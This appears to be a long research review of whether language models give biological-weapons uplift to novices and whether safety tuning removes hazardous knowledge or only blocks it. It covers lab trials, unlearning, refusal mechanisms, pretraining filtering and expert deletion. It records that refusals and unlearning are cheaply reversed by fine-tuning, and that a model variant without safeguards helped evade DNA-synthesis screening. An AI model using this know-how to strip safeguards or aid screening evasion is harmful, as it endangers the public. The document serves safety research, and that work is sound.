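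Third parties had removed the refusals from two of the open-weight models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley, citing other research, notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse, but the pilot does not report how much quality these two models lost. Their compliance rates show willingness to answer and don't show what share of requests got a useful answer.

Hadley describes all the figures as lower bounds, because each request got a single attempt with no follow-up. This is reasonable for the compliance figures, but the usefulness figures could be too high, since graders may give credit to plausible answers that wouldn't work. The article doesn't mention any base models, so the results can't be used to compare base and tuned versions.

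### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can test whether a model's answers help people by running trials, rather than guessing from the text. Early trials asked participants to write plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model. The two groups' plans were about equally viable (p = 0.64), but the models dated from summer 2023. A trial with GPT-4 also found no significant effect.

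In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

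The models were the strongest available at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was added near the end. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous exchanges, were turned off. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
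| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The top row represents four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial found no benefit on its main outcome. No individual task showed a significant difference among all participants either, though cell culture came close (p = 0.059). The cell culture difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but this is weaker evidence because attendance was not random. The group with language models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

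Other secondary results suggested a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the language-model group than in the comparison group. Using a statistical model fitted after seeing the data, they estimated that the language-model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the comparison group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

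The null result is weaker than it sounds because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial can rule out a very large benefit from these models for this kind of participant, but not a moderate one.

### Wrong advice and newer models

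One explanation for the result is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily get from a text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what correct handling looks like. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice was also a cause. They and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a step that needs no manual skill, in which participants in one core task chose which of the supplied materials to combine. The original analysis had counted 56 of 60 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, but many had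 requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones.

By the new count, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part was therefore up to 41%, about twice the 21% under the original count. Bad advice probably had a smaller effect than this difference suggests, because people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory.

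Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. That suggests a new trial would show a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Such trials are slow. One of the trial's organisers, in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, writes that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while the trial was running.

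The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if a later trial shows that they are too weak. It acknowledges that this wouldn't work for releases that can't be reversed, such as open weights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task makes a benefit that large unlikely for mid-2025 models.

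Computer-only tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?* (2026), points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or didn't recognise them.

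### From a good answer to a finished task

A long task can fail even if nearly all the advice is right. If each of n steps depends on advice that is correct with probability q, and the person notices and corrects a share d of the errors, the chance of getting through every step is

(q + (1 − q)d)ⁿ

Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and the advice on each is right 95% of the time. Someone who never notices an error finishes 36% of the time, someone who catches half of the errors 60%, and someone who catches nine in ten 90%. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and ignores mistakes in carrying them out, but it shows why the same text is more useful to a person who knows the subject. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

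Real laboratory work also produces problems that test questions leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) mentions failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Trained scientists have similar difficulties. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. The trial with novices also provided a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

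Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view. Experts had expected cell culture to depend on hands-on teaching, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. But very few completed all the core tasks, so success at one basic skill is weak evidence that a novice could complete a whole project.

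Turning an answer into a harmful result takes much less work when the text itself is the product. A fraudulent message or propaganda article is finished once written, though it still has to reach people and persuade them. The user can run code at once, and error messages help them correct it.

None of these trials gave participants a base model. A novice who struggled to get good advice from an assistant would probably do worse with a model that may answer a question with more questions. Someone who knows the subject and how to write prompts would be less hindered, and could also tune the base model into an assistant.

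## Whether safety tuning removes knowledge or only blocks access to it

Tuned models score about as well as their base versions on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, and their scores barely change after the refusals are removed. This suggests that safety tuning leaves the knowledge in the weights. Equal scores don't prove this, because a model might still recognise a fact among four options after losing the ability to use it. Researchers have therefore retrained tuned models, examined their internal activity and compared versions of the same model with different safeguards. Most of this evidence indicates that safety tuning blocks access to knowledge and removes little of it, and even methods designed to remove knowledge mostly hide it.

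### A test for removal

When a tuned model stops giving an answer, the answer may be gone or it may still be in the weights. One way to find out is to train the model on the missing subject and see how quickly the answers return. Let K₁ be the amount of training that brings the tuned model back to a given score, and K₀ the amount that brings a similar model to the same score if it never had the knowledge. The ratio

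ρ = K₁ / K₀

is close to 1 if tuning removed the knowledge and close to 0 if tuning only blocked it. If the tuned model needs 50 examples and the control model needs 5,000, ρ is 0.01.

Relearning experiments are hard to control. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that many studies report relearning speed without a reliable baseline. Recovery in 100 steps is little evidence that a model kept the knowledge if a model never trained on the subject would also learn it in 100 steps. The control should also match the tuned model in size and general ability, since a more capable model learns new material faster.

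Deeb and Roger give a stricter definition of their own. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the procedure that is supposed to remove the fact, then removal is complete only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, someone who studied the changed weights by any means could do no better than chance at working out the year. A model could fail this definition and still pass the cost test, if the weights held a trace of the fact that was harder to recover than the fact is to teach. The cost test is enough for judging safety, because such a trace would be no use to an attacker.

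### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested relearning in small models that write children's stories. Some of the stories in pretraining had a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. They compared these models with a control that had seen no twists in pretraining.

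They tried three ways of suppressing twists. The most effective reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in the control, so it gives the fairest comparison.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
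| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

One tuned model reached 81% within 300 steps, while the control needed between 300 and 3,000. That would make ρ roughly a tenth, though the measurements are too widely spaced for a precise estimate. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each figure probably comes from only 16 stories, and the early differences could be due to chance. The prediction error is better evidence, because in the tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

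Another experiment suggests why the skill came back so quickly. Jain and colleagues pretrained a small model to count how often the letters a, b and c occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a model can get them all right by counting a, as before, and adding one. The fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where x is the string, f is the old skill and g is a small change that the paper calls a wrapper.

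After this fine-tuning, the model no longer reported how many times the letter "a" occurred. But a simple classifier could still read the count from the network's internal activity, and when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to restore the skill. Counting letters is very different from having hazardous knowledge, and a plot twist is more a writing habit than a fact, but the experiments show that a model can stop doing something entirely while keeping nearly all of the mechanism for it.

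### Toxic components that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in a real language model, the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Part of each layer in such a network adds up a set of fixed vectors:

output = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the network's current internal state and σ is a simple fixed function. Each vᵢ makes certain words more likely, and mᵢ sets how strongly it does so, depending on how well x matches a second vector, kᵢ. The researchers identified the 128 vectors vᵢ that pointed most strongly towards toxic text. Several clearly made insults and swearwords more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors while the model wrote lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors contribute to toxic output.

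The team then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that makes the better text in each pair more likely and the worse text less likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text, the score fell to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but mᵢ did, because many small adjustments across the layers moved x away from the states that activate those vectors. Lee and colleagues conclude that training bypassed the capability rather than removing it, and they could easily restore the toxic behaviour.

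The result is convincing because the researchers identified the components that produce toxic text, showed that they matter, and found them intact after tuning. Nearly unchanged weights alone would be weak evidence, since a short round of fine-tuning moves weights only slightly even when it teaches something new. However, the study covers only one small model from 2019 and an offensive style, which may be stored differently from facts about chemistry or biology.

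### Changes in the first words of a reply

If safety tuning removed knowledge, a tuned model would be worse than its base version at predicting tokens throughout a harmful answer, including the technical parts in the middle. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and found that safety tuning mostly changes predictions of the first few tokens.

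The probability of a complete answer y to a request x is a product over its tokens,

P(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so a model can make an answer very rare by lowering only the first few factors. Suppose a base model gives each of the first three tokens of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, and tuning cuts each to 0.01. The answer becomes 125,000 times less likely, even if every later factor stays the same. A model that still predicts those later tokens as well as before must still have the information they contain. This agrees with the earlier finding that Olmo 3's base model gave very different shares of harmful replies depending on how the reply began.

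Safety tuning doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training schedule and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of 200 unsafe replies. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged schedule. This kind of training should make refusals harder to get around, but only a relearning test could show whether the facts are gone, because a low probability deep in a reply doesn't prove it.

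*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs that a model has recognised harmful content become clearer as its reply gets longer. These signs appear mostly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn and only faintly in the text itself. Standard tuning seems to make this recognition affect the model's behaviour much more at the start of a reply than later on.

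### Refusal inside the network

Knowledge could easily survive safety tuning if refusal has its own mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced chat models' refusals to one direction in their activation space, which was both necessary and sufficient for refusing.

Research from 2025 found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026). Other work from that year found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may answer a request that it still represents as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to refusals made because the model lacked the ability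 or the request was unclear. All 11 kinds shared a core, with extra components that mainly affected the style of the refusal.

A reasoning model's refusals may depend partly on text it has written itself. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that, in one eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, the written reasoning reinforced refusals, so changing the model's internal activity alone had less effect than in ordinary chat models.

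The training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: on example answers, on examples with written reasoning about safety, and on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives their results for Llama. The first column of figures is the share of StrongREJECT requests, some of them disguised, that got a harmful answer. The second is the share of harmless requests, worded to look dangerous, that the model refused.

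| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Example answers | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Better and worse answers | 1.2% | 34.4% |

In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle or later layers after training on example answers or on pairs, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. No method achieved all three of the following: refusals spread across many components, intact general ability and easy correction. In nearly all the tuned models, even the first layer contributed to refusal. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the concept of harmfulness comes from pretraining and that tuning then builds a response to it. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) likewise traces harmful output to the late layers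 of both base and instruction-tuned models, though its evidence for individual "gating" neurons is weak.

These complications show that the block created by refusal training is more complex than a single switch, and that its form depends on the model and the training. They do not imply that the training removes knowledge. A block spread over many components may be harder to disable, but the model can still retain the knowledge.

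### Questions that models refuse but can answer

The most direct evidence comes from *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, in which Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, both with the four answer options and as open questions. They asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times to see which questions each model tended to refuse.

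Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice form. They chose the right option about as often for questions they refused in open form as for questions they never refused, and in some subjects Llama did better on those it usually refused. The refusals therefore weren't a sign of ignorance. A search for phrases such as "I can't" could have counted honest statements of inability as refusals, but then accuracy on the refused questions should have been lower.

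In Llama, the signal for refusing an open question built up gradually from about the 11th layer. When the question was multiple-choice, the refusal signal stayed flat, and the model selected a letter between the 15th and 18th layers. Disabling ten of the components that select the letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5% and lowered the probability of the correct letter from 77% to about 65%. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, but this explains only part of the difference between formats, and the effect was weaker in Qwen.

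### Equally safe models with different histories

If safety tuning erased what a model had learned earlier, two models that end with the same safety training should be alike internally. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, tested this with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model. One had only safety training, on 1,000 examples, and the other learned from 1,000 harmful answers before the same safety training. On average, both versions complied with under 1% of 320 harmful requests.

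The researchers then examined the internal activity of both versions while they wrote safe replies. At four points in each reply, a tool translated the activity of each layer into the 20 words it most favoured. A language model judged whether each word named a harmful goal or a means to one, without being told which version it came from. In the layers from the middle to near the end, the versions with a harmful history had more such words, but only by 0.07 per list of 20 in the smallest model, 0.11 in the middle one and 0.07 in the largest, or about one extra word in every 10 to 15 lists. The difference was reversed in one of the eight categories of harm in the smallest model and in two in the largest.

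The two versions also reacted differently to the same further harmful training. The table shows the share of harmful requests each version complied with after the smallest and largest amounts of that training.

| Model | Safety training only, smallest amount | Harmful history, smallest amount | Safety training only, largest amount | Harmful history, largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19% | 25% | 27% | 30% |
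| 4B | 33% | 45% | 41% | 41% |
| 7B | 43% | 47% | 46% | 51% |

These are averages over three training runs. The early gap is clear for the 4B model but disappears by the end. For the 7B model, the early gap of four percentage points could be chance, because results at the smallest amount varied by seven or eight points between runs.

Yang and colleagues have good evidence that safety training leaves traces of earlier training, at least in small models from 2024. Their experiment can't show how much hazardous knowledge remained, because both versions had the same pretraining and the harmful examples may have taught willingness more than facts. The versions with no earlier training on harmful examples are just as informative, because they went from almost no compliance to between 19% and 43% after little further training. Their refusals were also easy to remove and had only blocked abilities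 they already had.

### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without refusals

Refusal and ability are also separate in one of the strongest current models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model, released in November 2026, in several variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. One task measured whether a variant would help evade the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

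| Variant | Requests refused on this task |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Separate safety classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Separate safety classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this task even with the separate classifiers off. OpenAI supplied the updated version about a week after SecureBio reported the problem. In the production variants, the refusals came from system-level blocks outside the model, so nothing about its weights can be inferred from them. With those classifiers off, the updated model itself refused.

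Knowledge scores did stay level. On the Virology Capabilities Test, four variants scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. However, these scores leave out any questions a variant refused. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its accuracy on the full set could lie anywhere from

(1 − r)a to (1 − r)a + r

If a model gets 60% of the questions it answers right, its accuracy on the full test could be anywhere from 57% to 62% if it refuses 5% of the questions, but from 30% to 80% if it refuses half. Which questions a model refuses can matter in practice. In an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio noted that two other models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones they answered. The level scores for Astra are what we would expect from gating, but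 they are strong evidence for it only if refusals on the virology test were rare.

The variant without safeguards, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls a "railfree" or helpful-only model, gives firmer evidence. It scored 69.8% on the DNA screening task that the updated version and the production variants always refused. The task required carrying out several steps rather than answering multiple-choice questions, so the variant showed that it could apply its knowledge. Testers can't measure this ability directly in a variant that refuses every request. But the variants came from one checkpoint and OpenAI changed the refusals within days, so the simplest explanation is that the refusing variants also had the ability.

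### Methods that try to remove knowledge

Unlike safety tuning, unlearning methods aim to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, ideally without harming the rest. Developers would like these methods to work because repeating pretraining without the dangerous text is very expensive.

One simple method meant to remove knowledge reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, making the model worse at predicting it, while training normally on other text. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity only when it processes hazardous material. Both can sharply lower scores on tests of the targeted knowledge.

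The lower scores after unlearning can largely be reversed. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another unlearning method on WMDP and a new set of biology questions. Simple changes to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold, and further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. The unrelated data can't have taught the models the missing facts, which suggests the models had retained them. Both methods also reduced general ability.

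If an unlearned model answers correctly after being retrained on the hazardous material itself, it may just have learned the facts again, so the test does not show that unlearning left them in place. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them would not help anyone guess the others. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the last fifth. Retraining could not have taught the model the facts in that last fifth, so any it recovered must have been in the weights throughout.

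Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One set of facts concerned the years of major 20th-century events, another came from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and a third was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test set had 157 questions. The researchers did the unlearning on plain text and the testing on multiple-choice questions, so that a model couldn't pass just by avoiding one format. They measured

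recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one case, RMU caused accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep to fall to 25%, and retraining still recovered the supposedly deleted years.

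The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses, but most of the information had still survived. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower it to 80%.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether their method could detect facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. A failure to recover facts would be less conclusive, because if a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

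These experiments tested unlearning, not refusal training. But if methods designed to delete knowledge leave most of it in the weights, training that only teaches a model to refuse is unlikely to delete more.

### Forgetting and other evidence for removal

Tuning does remove some knowledge. In the letter-counting experiments, a higher learning rate sometimes weakened the old skill inside the network as well as in the output, mainly when pretraining had included few examples of the new task. In an experiment described earlier, full fine-tuning on harmless data also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's general-knowledge score. Heavy enough tuning could remove hazardous facts along with other knowledge.

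Such forgetting isn't aimed at dangerous material, though, and developers try to avoid it because it makes the product worse. A lower score may also exaggerate how much the model has forgotten, since the stories experiment and the work on unlearning both show that a model can perform badly on something and then quickly recover the ability.

The best evidence for removal comes from Deeb and Roger themselves. They fine-tuned a model on randomly invented birthdays, applied unlearning, and repeated their split test. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy on the held-out birthdays was at most 35%. Guessing gives 25%, and a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining. By that comparison, these two methods came close to removing the knowledge. The third method, RMU, left most of the birthdays recoverable.

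The researchers suspect that brief fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to erase. They used only one dataset of facts taught this way, and they warn that tests on recently taught facts make unlearning look more reliable than it is. Most hazardous knowledge in a language model comes from pretraining, and the same unlearning methods failed on knowledge learned at that stage.

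The reliance on multiple-choice questions is a more general weakness. Safety tuning could damage a model's ability to write a long, accurate procedure without affecting its ability to recognise the right option. The equal WMDP scores, the comparison of refused and answered questions, and the split test would not reveal such damage. The DNA screening result for Astra is evidence against such damage, but it comes from one model and one task.

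No one seems to have fully tested whether safety tuning removes hazardous knowledge. A full test would compare a safety-tuned model with a control of the same size that had never learned the material, give both the same further training, and have experts grade their written answers instead of scoring multiple-choice questions. The control is the expensive part because it requires pretraining a model on text without the hazardous material.

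## Models that never learned the hazardous material

A model whose pretraining text never contained the hazardous material would be useful as a control, and it might also be safer to release. Removing a model's refusals won't reveal facts it never learned, so leaving the material out could protect even a base model that anyone can download. Several teams have now trained such models. Their ignorance withstands much more retraining than safeguards added after pretraining do, but anyone who already has the missing text can still reverse it for less than $100 in computing.

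### Filtering biology out of the training text

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute designed a two-stage filter. They first had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the topics covered by the biology part of WMDP. A program then searched the pretraining collection for those terms and kept the 91.58% of documents that contained too few to need further review. A small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents judged the rest, since a harmless news story may also mention pathogens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

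For the first 500 billion tokens, the team filtered with the keyword list alone, discarding every document it flagged (8.42%). The last 50 billion tokens were a mid-training phase with more instructional and specialised text. In that phase, the strong filter again discarded every flagged document (9.36%), while the weak filter discarded only those the classifier also rejected (4.96%). The classifier would have kept nearly half of the documents the strong filter discarded in mid-training, so the strong filter probably removed a lot of harmless biology.

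Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach that total. All were base models, with no separate instruction tuning. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original biology questions.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on the fill-in version of the test, which hides the answer options. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a network's internal activity on hazardous text. Filtering caused no apparent net loss in general abilities outside biology.

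O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about the hazardous topics, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the mid-training text. This often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested how quickly the models could learn the missing subject by training them on it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training safeguards. Those safeguards would score below about 0.1 on the relearning ratio ρ described earlier, which is far closer to blocking than to removal.

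Even continued training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores, because those models had little suppressed knowledge to recover.

The protection is modest in absolute terms, because 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the models' training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such retraining run costs about $50, so teaching a model a narrow subject is cheap even when the knowledge is missing.

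O'Brien and colleagues think finding the right text would be the harder part. They suggest that a good collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than the published science they used. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort spent on a collection affects the result.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. Given the abstracts, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, so the two methods complement each other, though no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the text with a search tool could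 simply read it. That is less reassuring when the person is a novice who needs the model to explain it.

These models were small by current standards, and the experiment covered only biology. It also used harmless stand-in questions, which have the weaknesses described earlier, so it can't show how well a filtered model would handle a realistic dangerous task.

### Narrower filters and finer ones

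Anthropic's filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of recognising harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harm, did best on machine-written test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so they used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

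They also tried having Sonnet check the small model's choices. Pretraining on text filtered this way slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, perhaps because real web pages differ from the machine-written test documents. The small model alone worked better. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and since guessing gives 25%, the reduction was

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

or a third of what the model knew beyond chance. Tests of prose, code, general knowledge and natural science showed no significant loss. But two-thirds of the measured knowledge survived, in a model that had little to begin with, and Chen and colleagues left retraining for future work.

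A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents will miss hazardous passages in otherwise harmless ones, and a model can learn from those passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

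At the largest model size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering worked far better than document filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

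The effect grew with the size of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These results are evidence against the worry that a larger model will infer the missing facts from the remaining training data. But the largest of these models is about a hundredth the size of Beam, and a much more capable model might still infer them.

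### Protein models

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute and several partners published the study by Maiwald and colleagues, which was less encouraging about filtering. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from words, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release them as open weights. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify such releases.

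The researchers trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins it rose by about 0.23 either way, so the filter was selective. When the researchers removed only some viral families, predictions for the remaining families hardly changed.

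Retraining on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. The three-billion-parameter model was the most expensive to retrain, needing at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of its pretraining, and costing between $47 and $79. At the same prices, the 650-million-parameter model cost about $15. The researchers had expected larger models to recover from less text. Larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind. The cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

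An attacker also wouldn't have much trouble finding the data, since most protein sequences are public. O'Brien and colleagues' argument about the difficulty of collecting text therefore applies only weakly here. The protein study is limited because the researchers trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original models of this type. They also measured skill with viral proteins, which isn't the same as an ability to cause harm.

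Tests of a model's outputs may also miss harmful knowledge that remains after filtering. The company Scale, which tested filtered genome models with several universities and research groups, reports that such knowledge may persist in the models' hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

### Cutting knowledge out of a finished model

Filtering requires a new pretraining run, so it can't help with an existing model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, propose moving the hazardous knowledge into one part of a trained network and then deleting that part. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which part of each layer consists of many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

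The first step is to find the experts that hazardous text uses most. For each expert i, the researchers calculate

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous text) − fᵢ(general text)

where fᵢ is how often the router chooses that expert. Subtracting the second term rules out experts that are busy with every kind of text. They copy the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer and weaken the originals. Training then continues on both kinds of text, but hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the copies.

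Finally, the researchers delete the copies and apply a light version of RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. A developer could keep the full model for approved users and publish the reduced one.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The further training in the last two rows used 250 million tokens of general instruction data with the life-science parts left out.

| Version | Qwen3.5 35B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B |
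|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Further training before the final deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Further training after the deletion | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

In Qwen3.5, the deletion and RMU together lowered the general-knowledge score from 82.4% to 77.2%, with much of the loss in biology and health. Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row because ordinary unlearning did much worse under the same further training. With RMU alone, their Qwen3.5 baseline went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%.

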